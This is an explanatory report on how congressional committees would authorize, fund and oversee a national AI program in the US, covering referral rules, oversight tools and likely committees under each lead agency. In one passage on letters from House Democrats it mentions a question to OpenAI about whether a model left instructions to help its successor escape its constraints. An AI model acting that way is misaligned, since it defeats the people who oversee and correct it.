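# Congressional committee jurisdiction and oversight of a national AI program

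## What would a national AI program be, and what can Congress do to control it?

A national AI program is a federally directed and funded effort to develop advanced AI. Under regulation, by contrast, private companies build the systems and the government sets conditions on their work. A national program would need a lead agency, meaning the department or office with the main responsibility for the program and its budget. Congress oversees the executive branch mainly through committees, each with its own departments and subjects, so different members would oversee the program if it were in the Department of Energy than if it were in the Pentagon.

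As of December 2026, the United States has no state-run project to build general AI, meaning a system that could do most of the intellectual work people do. Private companies build the leading general models. But several federal efforts are close to such a project, and a president who wanted a national program would probably start from one of them.

### Federal AI work in late 2026

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", the wartime program that built the atomic bomb. The Energy Secretary carries out the mission within the Department of Energy, while the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, leads it across the government. The plan centers on a computing platform that joins the national laboratories'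 supercomputers to cloud services and federal scientific data. Researchers would use it to train large models for particular scientific fields and to build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate experiments.

The mission has grown quickly. According to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), Kratsios announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments in July 2026, over 15 agencies are taking part, and the Energy Department selected 278 projects. The mission's listed problems range from childhood cancer and the electricity grid to the design and certification of nuclear weapon components.

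The models are tools for separate scientific problems, not an attempt at general AI, and the Energy Department relies on industry for much of the rest. *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, an analysis from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, points out that the Manhattan Project had one goal, while the Energy Department's list for Genesis had 26. It also puts industry's investment in new AI data centers at over $100 billion and suggests that the department might do better as a coordinator than as a leader. The department has signed memorandums of understanding with 24 or more organizations, among them Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic.

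The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies buy most of their AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) directs them to adopt the most advanced commercial models and adapt them to their missions. They may develop AI internally when commercial products don't meet their security or mission needs. *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, from the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), lists eight companies that will supply AI for the department's classified networks, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX. More than 1.3 million of the department's personnel have used GenAI.mil, its general AI platform.

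The Pentagon goes further, asking Congress for $29.5 billion in fiscal year 2027 under the heading "AI Arsenal" to build secure data centers and fill them with government-owned AI supercomputers, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. Machines on that scale could presumably train a large model as well as run one, so a national program could take over this piece of current federal work more readily than any other. The request covers infrastructure and does not commit the Pentagon to building a frontier model.

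Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, 2026, using his preferred name for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, alongside the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. It coordinates federal policy and reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press story *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (ABC News, 2026). *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) also lists the vice president and the defense and Treasury secretaries as members. The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for.

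So far the Force only lightly supervises private AI developers. It builds nothing itself and has no laboratory or program budget. *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (The News International, 2026) notes that Trump did not say at the launch what powers it would have. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that at its first official meeting, on October 15, the Force adopted a charter and commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers. Emil Michael, the Pentagon technology chief, is to set up a system for AI companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and similar incidents. The Force did not take up any new laws or rules at the meeting. The arrangement does, however, give the director of national intelligence a first claim on the subject.

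### Committees, and the difference between authorizing, funding and overseeing

Standing committees are permanent committees listed in each chamber's rules, 20 in the House and 16 in the Senate. The rules give each committee a jurisdiction, which is a recognized right to handle bills and oversight on certain subjects. Each chamber refers a new bill to one or more of these committees, based mainly on the bill's subject. Standing committees have legislative authority, which means they can receive bills, rewrite them and report them to the full chamber for a vote.

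A chamber sets up a select committee by resolution to handle a particular subject. Many select committees, including the House select committee on China, can investigate but cannot report bills. The two intelligence committees are also called "select," but they are permanent in practice and write legislation. A joint committee has members from both chambers. Today's joint committees, such as the Joint Economic Committee, mostly study and advise.

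Each chamber has an Appropriations committee, whose 12 subcommittees write the bills that provide money for the agencies they cover. Most other standing committees are authorizing committees, which write the laws that create programs and set their powers and limits.

Two bills from 2026 show how Congress divides authorizing from appropriating. The annual defense policy bill from the House Armed Services Committee (2026) begins "To authorize appropriations" for the military and for the Energy Department's defense work. The bill from the House Appropriations Committee (2026) begins "Making appropriations", and only this kind of bill puts money in the Pentagon's accounts. According to the Congressional Research Service, House Armed Services proposed authorizing $1.7 billion more than the Pentagon had requested for selected weapons. The committee was stating what the program should be, but the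 appropriators were free to provide less.

A president can also start a program before Congress has voted on it. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) noted that the Genesis order committed no funding. According to IFP, most of the early awards came from the Energy Department's regular annual budget and its laboratories' research funds, with some money from a large 2025 budget law. Congress got a separate vote on the mission's future only when the administration asked for $1.2 billion more for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which would support Genesis and build new supercomputers. The House signaled that it would leave the money out, and the Senate was still deliberating when IFP wrote. A national AI program could likewise begin under existing powers and with existing money, and face a separate vote in Congress only once it needed more of either. Because general AI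 is so expensive, this would probably happen early.

The third activity is oversight, which means checking how an agency uses the powers and money it already has. Authorizing and Appropriations committees both conduct oversight, as do two committees with government-wide reach, the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform and the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs.

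### The tools of oversight and who controls them

Oversight of a technology that could fail dangerously should be judged by safety accountability, meaning whether someone outside the program can learn of a safety failure, demand an explanation and compel a correction. Congress has several relevant tools, and different parts of Congress control them.

Hearings are the most familiar oversight tool. Officials or experts answer members' questions, usually in public. The committee's chair, who comes from the majority party, decides whether to hold a hearing and chooses most of the witnesses. Many hearings are routine, including those on an agency's yearly budget. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, a briefing paper for one of these, breaks down a $53.91 billion request that includes $7.14 billion for science and $32.80 billion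 for the agency that maintains nuclear weapons. If the Energy Department ran a national AI program, its budget hearing would be an obvious place to ask about safety each year. House rules also entitle the minority to at least one day of its own witnesses once a hearing is under way, but the minority cannot start one.

A subpoena is a legal order to testify or hand over documents. House and Senate rules let committees issue one by majority vote. Many House committees let the chair issue subpoenas without a vote, while some Senate committees require either a vote or the consent of the ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. Since the majority party holds the chair and most of the seats, the minority normally cannot issue a subpoena by itself, but it can succeed if enough majority members vote with it. In July 2025, three Republicans on a House Oversight subcommittee joined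 Democrats to pass a Democrat's motion, 8 to 2, to subpoena the Justice Department's files on Jeffrey Epstein.

House Democrats sought answers from AI companies in August 2026, after a series of security incidents, but could not compel them. On August 10, Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, sent three letters. In the first, he and other Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson for public hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies under oath. The other two went to OpenAI and Anthropic. Twenty-nine members signed the letter to OpenAI, which set a deadline of August 24. Stanciuc (2026), in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*, reports that one of the questions was whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints. OpenAI had no legal duty to answer. As Stanciuc explains, members of the minority can neither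 convene a hearing nor compel a witness, so those decisions were up to Johnson and the Republican chairs.

Congress would have had more power over OpenAI's work in some ways if that work had been a federal program, since Congress does not set OpenAI's budget and the Senate does not confirm its chief executive. But a federal agency, unlike a company, can classify its records, and the president can claim executive privilege, the asserted right to keep certain internal communications from Congress. Subpoenas are also harder to enforce against officials. A chamber can vote to hold a witness in contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it has long declined to do so when the president has claimed privilege. The chamber can sue instead, but that can be slow. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019 and did not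 hear his testimony until June 2021.

Reporting requirements avoid some of this trouble, because the agency has to provide the information on a schedule. Congress usually writes them into law, so they need a majority in both chambers and either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each to override a veto. Committees also request reports in the documents that accompany bills. Agencies generally comply with these requests, though they lack the force of law.

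The current AI programs report to the White House. Under the Genesis order, the Energy Secretary sends the president a yearly report on the platform's capabilities and results, through the science adviser and the budget director. Under the June 2026 memorandum, agencies are to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, including those on reliable and controllable AI. An agency head who grants an exception must notify two White House aides in writing within 30 days. Neither document requires that Congress receive copies of these reports or notices. The Genesis report does not have to cover safety incidents, so a law that only required sending it to Congress would do little for safety accountability.

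Only the Senate can confirm nominees. The president nominates the heads of departments and many of their deputies, the committee with jurisdiction questions them, and a simple majority of the Senate approves or rejects them. Senators can use the hearing to get promises from nominees, such as a promise to report accidents promptly. But they question a nominee about the job as it stands at the time, and its duties can change later. Clayton appeared before the Senate Intelligence Committee on July 15, 2026, less than three months before Trump added the AI task force to the director's duties. White House staff such as Wiles need no confirmation, so a president who ran a national AI program from the White House could choose its actual leader without the Senate's approval.

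Of Congress's tools, funding limits come closest to forcing a program to correct a problem. A spending bill can forbid an agency to use any of its money for a stated purpose, or withhold money until the agency meets a condition. For example, Congress could bar a program from training a larger model until outside experts had tested the last one. An official who spends money in violation of such a limit breaks the law. The Appropriations committees usually draft these provisions, both chambers must pass them, and the president must sign the bill or lose the money in it.

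The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is Congress's auditor. Its staff examine an agency's records, interview its officials and publish findings with recommendations. Congress can order a review by law, and GAO gives equal priority to requests from committee chairs and ranking members. A GAO review is therefore the only significant oversight tool that the minority can start on its own. However, agencies can ignore GAO's recommendations, and a review commonly takes about a year, which is a long time in AI. GAO also has less legal power to force access to information about intelligence activities, which matters if Clayton's office or another intelligence agency ends up in charge.

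### What changes on January 3, 2027

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterm elections and take control when the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027. They will then chair and hold a majority on every standing committee, which will allow them to call hearings and issue subpoenas. Casar's questions to OpenAI could be reissued as subpoenas, but Casar would still need a chair's signature or a committee vote, because membership in the majority alone does not confer subpoena power.

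*Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects what lawmakers say they will investigate. Many of the latest entries concern the chipmaker Nvidia and the Commerce Department's enforcement of export controls. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker, has promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of both. Republicans had already begun looking into Nvidia through the House Intelligence, Foreign Affairs and China select committees, which arranged a joint interview with its chief executive, Jensen Huang, for December 1. In November, Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat, also called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify under oath, but could not require it.

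The tools that need a new law change much less. Trump can veto a reporting requirement or a funding limit, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. Democrats will have more leverage over spending bills, which the administration needs, and over nominees, whom a Democratic Senate can reject alone. They may also be able to stop some of the Pentagon's plans by doing nothing. The AI Arsenal request relies on money from a $350 billion package that the Pentagon wanted to pass through reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets a united majority act without the other party. *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 spending plans* (McDougal, 2026) found in August that none of the defense committees' published bills addressed the package. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Where Things Stand with the Pentagon’s $350 Billion Reconciliation Request* predicted before the election that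 Democrats would block it if they won either chamber.

The Super Intelligence Force's 120 days run out in February 2027. Democratic chairs will decide whether Clayton has to explain the results in public.

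## How is it decided which committee handles a new subject?

The midterms settled which party will hold the committee chairs in January 2027, but which committees handle AI depends mainly on referral, the process of assigning bills to committees. In each chamber, a parliamentarian, who is a nonpartisan expert on procedure, makes nearly all referral decisions under written rules. The House usually sends a bill to every committee with jurisdiction over part of it, while the Senate usually sends the whole bill to one committee.

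### Referral in the House

House Rule X lists the subjects that belong to each standing committee. When a member introduces a bill, the parliamentarian, acting for the Speaker, compares its provisions with that list. Under Rule XII, the Speaker must let each committee with jurisdiction over a provision consider it, as far as feasible. If several committees qualify, the Speaker names the one responsible for the bill's main subject as the primary committee, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the House*. The others usually get additional referrals at the same time. Each committee receives the whole bill but should act only on the parts within its jurisdiction.

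The Speaker can also make a sequential referral, in which another committee gets the bill only after an earlier one has reported it. Sequential referrals always carry a deadline. Once the primary committee has reported, the Speaker usually sets a deadline for the additional committees too, and a committee that misses it loses the bill. Because the primary committee rarely faces a deadline, it can stop a bill by not acting on it, which the other committees usually can't do.

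One subject can fall under many committees. Transportation and Infrastructure handles road construction, Appropriations handles annual road funding, Ways and Means handles the gasoline tax, and Energy and Commerce handles car safety.

Until 1975, each House bill went to a single committee. Sending a bill to several committees may make it harder to pass. In *The Nature of Congressional Committee Jurisdictions*, the political scientist David King (1994) reports that in 1983 and 1984 the House passed 7.2% of the measures it had sent to several committees at once and nearly 17% of those it had sent to one. But a parliamentarian told King that many of the shared bills had no chance of passing anyway, so there was no harm in giving every committee a piece.

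### Referral in the Senate

Senate Rule XXV has a similar list of subjects, but Rule XVII sends each bill to the committee whose subject predominates in it. According to *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the Senate* (Oleszek, 2021), that is generally the subject the bill covers at greatest length. A bill mainly about private forests goes to the Agriculture Committee even if some of its sections cover federal forests, which belong to Energy and Natural Resources. The exception is a bill that raises revenue, which goes to the Finance Committee even if the tax takes up only a few lines.

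Sending a Senate bill to two committees normally takes unanimous consent, so one senator can block it. The majority and minority leaders can also propose it in a joint motion, but apparently no leaders had done so by 2021. Under Senate Rule XVII, the presiding officer formally decides disputes over which committee gets a bill, and the full Senate can overturn the decision on appeal.

Under Rule XIV, a senator can also keep a bill out of committee by objecting at the right moment, which puts it directly on the Senate's calendar. The bill would probably still need the support of the committee it skipped to get a vote. The Senate refers nominations using the same Rule XXV list of subjects as bills, usually to a single committee, so the list would also affect which senators questioned the head of a new AI agency.

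### Why AI has no home committee

Neither the House's nor the Senate's list of committee subjects mentions artificial intelligence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Jurisdiction and Referral*, most of the House list, Rule X, comes from old precedents that Congress wrote down in 1946, and several later revisions left gaps and overlaps. The Senate's list is also dated. The *Standing Rules of the Senate* still assign the Panama Canal to the Commerce Committee and nursing home construction to the Banking Committee.

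Both lists mostly name broad areas of policy, and AI falls within many of them. Senate Commerce can claim AI under "interstate commerce" and under technology research and policy. Armed Services has military research, Judiciary has copyright and civil liberties, and the committee on health and labor has working conditions. Export controls, which limit who abroad can buy advanced chips, belong to Banking in the Senate and to Foreign Affairs in the House. Full committees create their own subcommittees, so having a subcommittee with "Artificial Intelligence" in its name gives House Judiciary no claim against other committees.

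Hearings are spread across even more committees than bills are, because a committee can hold a hearing without a referral. The rules of both chambers treat oversight separately from legislative authority. Some committees interpret their oversight duties broadly, and AI now affects how a great many laws work.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chaired a hearing on "rogue" AI agents on September 30, 2026. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that he used it to promote an upcoming bill that would make companies liable for attacks by their agents. Hawley could question witnesses about AI, but he could not schedule a committee vote on his main AI bill because it was then before the Commerce Committee, on which he does not sit.

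AI was already spread across many committees in 2023, when Congress first took a strong interest in chatbots. The Brennan Center's *Congress Is Woefully Unprepared to Regulate Tech* (2023) counted at least 10 AI hearings between March and early July of that year, in eight committees or subcommittees. In May 2026, a guide for congressional staff from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, covered 15 full committees with a role in AI, eight in the Senate and seven in the House. The guide counts committees rather than hearings, and some of the actions it lists are bills, so comparing the two figures does not show how fast interest has grown. The guide also undercounts the committees involved, since it leaves out both Appropriations committees and House Oversight and Government Reform.

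### How committees gain new subjects

When a member writes a bill on a subject that no rule names, the parliamentarian must still refer it to a committee. King calls the subjects in the written rules a committee's statutory jurisdiction, and those it has gained through past referrals its common law jurisdiction. Referrals work much like court precedents, so once a committee has received a bill on a new subject, later bills of the same type go there too. According to the notes in the *Rules of the House of Representatives*, even a mistaken referral of a public bill in effect gives the committee jurisdiction if nobody corrects it.

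King examined 2,534 hearings of the House Commerce Committee, now called Energy and Commerce, from 1947 to 1990. Just after Congress reorganized its committees in 1946, over 90% of the committee's hearing work on bills fell within its written jurisdiction. By 1974, more than a third fell outside it. Over the full period, the committee gained 133 new subjects, about three a year. In 110 of those cases, the new subject came up with a bill the committee already had a right to handle.

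The committee's jurisdiction over health grew out of its work on trade and shipping. That work led to quarantine rules at seaports and, in 1798, to a federal hospital service for ports. In the 19th century the boilers of river steamboats often exploded, so the service put hospitals along the busiest rivers. When yellow fever and cholera arrived, it was the only federal health organization able to help. By 1900 the committee had broad jurisdiction over health, but the House did not write this into its rules until 1946.

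Hearings alone set no precedent, so King left hearings without a bill out of this analysis. But they can indirectly help a committee claim a new subject. When a bill could go to more than one committee, the parliamentarian considers the weight of its text and tends to favor the committee with the most relevant expertise. Members can build that expertise through hearings, then draft a bill that ties the new subject to one their committee already controls.

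The House Commerce Committee also gained jurisdiction over energy by working on the subject before House rules formally assigned it. In the mid-1970s no House committee clearly had charge of national energy policy. John Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, used a new Commerce subcommittee to hold hearings on energy strategy that filled eight large volumes. In 1977 the committee reported a bill creating the Department of Energy. When reformers then proposed a separate energy committee, Dingell led the other chairs in defeating it. In 1980 the House instead confirmed most of the jurisdiction Commerce had already taken, including the "general management of the Department of Energy". Those words are still in Rule X, and they would give Energy and Commerce a claim on any AI program in that department.

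King found that the larger reforms of 1946 and 1974 also mostly confirmed existing practice, so on his account a committee wins a rule change by doing the work first. Much of the 1946 wording came directly from older books of precedents. In 1974 Commerce gained consumer protection, which it had been working on for years. King told a House panel in 2003 (*Statement by Professor David C. King*) that it is almost impossible to get a majority of members to accept a significant change in their own committees' powers.

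King chose Commerce because people in Congress considered it the most expansionist House committee, so other committees have probably gained less jurisdiction. House leaders can prevent referrals from setting a precedent. When the House created a standing Homeland Security Committee in 2005, the Speaker announced that earlier referrals to a temporary committee on the subject would not count as precedents.

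A committee's strongest claim to a subject is having originated an existing law on it, because the House normally sends bills that amend a law to the committee that originated it. King told the temporary homeland security committee that, if a rule change looked unlikely, it should "aggressively amend" the law that created the Department of Homeland Security to bring more programs under its own oversight. In 1977, the Senate tried to discourage committees from expanding this way by letting senators object to committee amendments on subjects outside the committee's jurisdiction, but a committee can avoid the objection by writing a new bill of its own.

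Congress has not yet passed a major law on frontier AI. The committee that reports the first one will probably gain more lasting control of the subject than any committee has gained from hearings.

### Why members want jurisdiction

A committee staff director told King that jurisdiction decides who has a seat at the table when Congress makes important decisions: "If you're not at the table, you're a nobody." Jurisdiction also brings publicity. James Florio, who chaired a House subcommittee in the 1980s, described it as a forum for influencing public opinion, which he saw as a source of power. It can bring campaign money too, since companies tend to give to the members who write the rules for their industry. AI is especially attractive to committees because voters are worried about it and its companies are rich.

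Members are slow to give up jurisdiction. The Congressional Research Service's *Resolving House Committee Jurisdictional Disputes* quotes one House chairman as saying, "Nobody in this institution gives up jurisdiction they believe is rightfully theirs."

Political scientists disagree about why legislatures divide up subjects this way. In the distributive account, committees give members control over the policies that matter most to their voters and supporters, and members trade votes to protect one another's share. In the rival informational account, which King takes from Keith Krehbiel, committees serve the needs of the whole chamber. Members cannot study every complicated subject, so the chamber grants jurisdiction as a reward for specializing and relies on what the specialists learn.

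King thinks both accounts are partly right. Members pursue new subjects for electoral advantage, as King also argues in the 1997 book *Turf Wars*, but parliamentarians tend to send bills to the committees with relevant expertise. Together, the two accounts fit the record better than either does alone, though King tested the combination directly on only one new subject, magnetically levitated trains.

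If committees mainly collect expertise, dividing AI among them has some benefits, because Armed Services learns about military AI, Judiciary learns about copyright, and the chamber can draw on both. If committees mainly serve their members, they will compete to hold televised hearings with famous chief executives, and few will want the dull work of reading a laboratory's test results. A national AI program would need a good deal of that work, much of it done in private, where it would bring members little publicity.

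### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill on September 29, 2025 that shows how referral works for AI. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would create an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program in the Department of Energy. Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations would have to take part and, on request, give the department their code, training data and model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). A company that did not comply could not deploy its system in interstate or foreign commerce and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The program would also develop options for Congress, including nationalization, in case superintelligence seemed likely.

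The bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, not to Energy and Natural Resources. Senate referrals normally come without any explanation, but the rules suggest that the bill's subject mattered more than the agency involved. Rule XXV gives Energy and Natural Resources jurisdiction over energy policy and energy research, but not over the Department of Energy as such, whereas it gives Armed Services the Department of Defense by name. Almost none of the bill concerns energy. Apart from its definitions, most of the text concerns a program to test AI systems, which fits Commerce's jurisdiction over technology policy. Its main legal effect is a ban on deploying certain systems in interstate commerce.

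Senators have treated other Energy Department programs differently. The Future of Life Institute lists an earlier bill, the Department of Energy AI Act, under the Energy and Natural Resources Committee. That bill would have had the department help develop trustworthy AI for national security and infrastructure. A bill for a national AI program that built systems in the department's laboratories, without regulating private companies, would be more like that bill. The Commerce Committee could still claim it as technology research.

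Small changes to the Hawley-Blumenthal bill could also send it to a different committee. Except for the actual Senate referral, the table shows likely referrals under the rules, not a parliamentarian's decisions.

| Version of the bill | Likely Senate referral | Likely House referral |
|---|---|---|
| As written | Commerce (actual referral) | Energy and Commerce as primary, with Science also receiving it |
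| Program moves to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Commerce | Energy and Commerce and Science, with either as primary |
| Program moves to the Pentagon, with no rules for private companies | Armed Services | Armed Services |
| New tax on computing power | Finance | Ways and Means joins the original committees |
| New rule on which AI systems federal agencies may buy | Commerce, unless buying becomes the main subject | Oversight and Government Reform joins the original committees |
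| New export license for model weights | Commerce, unless exports become the main subject | Foreign Affairs joins the original committees |

The tax would make the greatest difference in the Senate, because even a short tax provision would move the whole bill out of the Commerce Committee. It would also create a constitutional problem, since bills that raise revenue must start in the House. A fine like the one in the present bill does not normally count as a tax. The line between taxes and fees is less clear, and a parliamentarian mentioned it to King as a source of changes in jurisdiction.

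Bills on buying or exporting AI have gone to other committees. Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs advanced the PREPARED for AI Act, which covers what federal agencies buy, and House Foreign Affairs advanced the ENFORCE Act, which covers export licenses for AI systems. House Science gets involved when a bill concerns NIST, the federal standards agency. LegiList's *HR 8819* (2026) records that a bill requiring agencies to follow NIST's framework for AI risk went to that committee in May 2026.

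The choice of office within a department can also affect which committee handles a program. AIP's *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act of 2026* (2026) describes a House bill from July that would create a similar evaluation program in the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains nuclear weapons. Armed Services has jurisdiction over military uses of nuclear energy, so it would have a much stronger claim to that program than to the one in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill.

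Sponsors know this and draft their bills accordingly. *Committee Jurisdiction, Congressional Behavior and Policy Outcomes* (de Figueiredo, 2011) uses a formal model to predict that some sponsors will propose a policy different from the one they want in order to get the bill to a particular committee. The model also predicts that fights over jurisdiction generally make the final policy more moderate. De Figueiredo examined these predictions using internet copyright bills from 1999 and 2000, a narrow test for a subject as broad as AI. Hawley could put legal liability at the center of a bill, which would then probably go to the Judiciary Committee, where he and Blumenthal both sit.

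As of June 2026, Commerce had taken no recorded action on the bill since its referral, and only one of the committee's 28 members had cosponsored it, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025), a page on a bill-tracking site. The committee's chair, Ted Cruz, also objects to creating a new AI panel, which could take the subject away from Commerce. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote in September 2026.

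The bill lapses when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. If the sponsors reintroduce the same text, precedent suggests it would go to the Commerce Committee again. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, is in line to become chair and has a competing plan. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that she released the plan in October and that it includes its own role for the government in testing AI.

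## Which committees would take charge under each possible lead agency?

The rules of the House and Senate name many departments and agencies but don't mention AI. A president who put a national AI program in one of those agencies would also choose most of its overseers in Congress. Bills about the program would usually go to the committees that already handle the agency, and those committees would hold most of the routine hearings.

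Of the possible lead agencies, the Pentagon is tied most closely to particular committees, because it falls mainly under one in each chamber. A White House office is tied least closely, because many committees could question it but few could control it.

### A $20 billion illustration

Suppose a national AI program costs $20 billion in its first year. It pays $15 billion for a secured data center at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a civilian Energy Department laboratory in Tennessee. It also pays $4 billion for a team that trains models and $1 billion for a unit that tests whether the models are safe.

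The table shows which committees would probably handle this program under each lead agency. The entries follow from the wording of the rules and from how Congress now divides its spending bills, but a parliamentarian could decide some of them differently.

| Lead agency | Main House authorizer | Main Senate authorizer | Funding subcommittee | Partial claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | Armed Services | Armed Services | Defense | House Science and Senate Energy and Natural Resources (the laboratory); Intelligence (any spying use) |
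| Intelligence agency | Intelligence | Intelligence | Defense | Armed Services, especially for the NSA; the laboratory's committees |
| Energy Department, civilian side | Science, with Energy and Commerce | Energy and Natural Resources or Commerce | Energy and Water Development | Armed Services (any weapons work) |
| Energy Department, with the data center at a weapons laboratory | Armed Services | Armed Services | Energy and Water Development | House Science, House Energy and Commerce, Senate Energy and Natural Resources |
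| Commerce Department (NIST) | Science, with Energy and Commerce | Commerce | Commerce, Justice, Science | The laboratory's committees; House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking (exports) |
| New independent agency | Probably Science | Probably Commerce | Depends on the law creating it | House Oversight and Senate Homeland Security (its creation); Armed Services |
| White House office | Oversight and Government Reform, or Science | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, or Commerce | Financial Services and General Government, or Commerce, Justice, Science | The committees of every agency that carries out its orders |

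### The Pentagon

House rules give the Armed Services Committee "the Department of Defense generally" and "scientific research and development in support of the armed services." The Senate gives its own Armed Services Committee the department and "military research and development." If the Pentagon led the program, the training team and the safety unit would both fall under these two committees. Oak Ridge would still be an Energy Department laboratory, so House Science and Senate Energy and Natural Resources could ask how the data center affected the laboratory's other work, but they would have little say in what the Pentagon did with the computers.

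In the House, one Armed Services subcommittee covers the Pentagon's AI policy and programs. The Senate Armed Services Committee divides similar work among subcommittees, according to the Future of Life Institute. Its cybersecurity subcommittee covers research on information technology, while its emerging threats subcommittee oversees the Pentagon's research chief and DARPA, the agency for high-risk military research.

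The main advantage of the Armed Services committees is their annual defense policy bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, so these committees can count on a yearly chance to add a reporting requirement or fix an old one. Few other authorizing committees have a comparable bill. Most successful federal lawmaking on AI since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 has happened through the NDAA, according to *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026).

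The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 became law in December 2025. It has a subtitle on AI and more AI provisions elsewhere, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) count nearly two dozen AI provisions in all. Many push the Pentagon to adopt AI faster, while others require it to write standards and frameworks for its use of AI.

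One of these provisions, which bears directly on a national AI program, orders the secretary of defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee of senior Pentagon officials. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) says the panel will study the military implications of artificial general intelligence and other advanced AI. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the panel. The Pentagon must report on its findings by January 31, 2027, to the "congressional defense committees," which federal law defines as the Armed Services and Appropriations committees. The provision does not entitle the Commerce, Science and Intelligence committees to a copy, although artificial general intelligence would affect their subjects too.

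By mid-October 2026, the House had passed its version of the fiscal 2027 National Defense Authorization Act and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. The Star's *China competition looms large in 2027 US defence bill* (2026) reported that AI, Taiwan and supply chains were among the main subjects of both versions. Many of the AI provisions are narrow. For example, a package of amendments from the House Armed Services Committee includes a three-year Army pilot program on protecting the data in AI systems. It also directs the Pentagon to assess how it will deploy code securely as AI-enabled cyber threats grow.

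Armed Services members tend to judge technology by whether it helps the United States stay ahead of China. In the preface to its summary of the 2027 bill, the Senate Armed Services Committee writes that competition with China and other adversaries will determine "whether the 21st century will be American-led." Members who see AI this way will probably ask why a national program isn't moving faster. They are less likely to ask how it will affect jobs or competition among AI companies, which other committees handle.

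The Armed Services committees do pay attention to safety. The steering committee is one of the few measures Congress has enacted specifically on general AI, and the Future of Life Institute notes that the fiscal 2025 act requires "positive human actions" in any use of nuclear weapons. Armed Services also has long experience of weapons testing, and its members can recognize a failed test. The greater danger is that members will see a safety problem as a reason for delay and weigh that delay against China's progress.

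A Pentagon program would also be a small part of a large budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $1.07 trillion. The hypothetical program would take up about 2% of that, and its safety unit about 0.1%. Members who also deal with shipbuilding, munitions and military pay could easily miss a cut to the safety unit.

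Because the defense bill is almost certain to pass, lawmakers also try to attach AI policy that has little to do with defense. In 2025 some Republicans wanted to use the bill to override state AI laws. Negotiators left the measure out despite Trump's support, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Armed Services leaders usually try to settle objections from other committees' chairs before accepting such a provision, since a fight over jurisdiction could delay the whole bill. So even if the Pentagon ran the national program, the Commerce committees would probably still have strong influence over any rules for private developers.

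### An intelligence agency

The House and Senate intelligence committees would take the lead if the program belonged to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. House Rule X gives the Intelligence Committee all bills relating to the director, the CIA and the National Intelligence Program (the budget for most national spying). Because the rule names the director, the committee's jurisdiction would depend little on whether training a general AI model counted as intelligence work.

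Jurisdiction could depend heavily on whether the work counts as intelligence if the lead agency is the National Security Agency (NSA), the part of the Pentagon that intercepts foreign communications and protects government systems. The *United States Senate Manual, 107th Congress* contains the 1976 resolution that created the Senate Intelligence Committee, and it covers the NSA's "intelligence activities", not the whole agency. House Rule X uses similar words for intelligence work outside the CIA and the office of the Director of National Intelligence. Training a model to translate intercepted phone calls would clearly qualify, but a general model that could also write software and design drugs might not, and Armed Services could claim it as military research.

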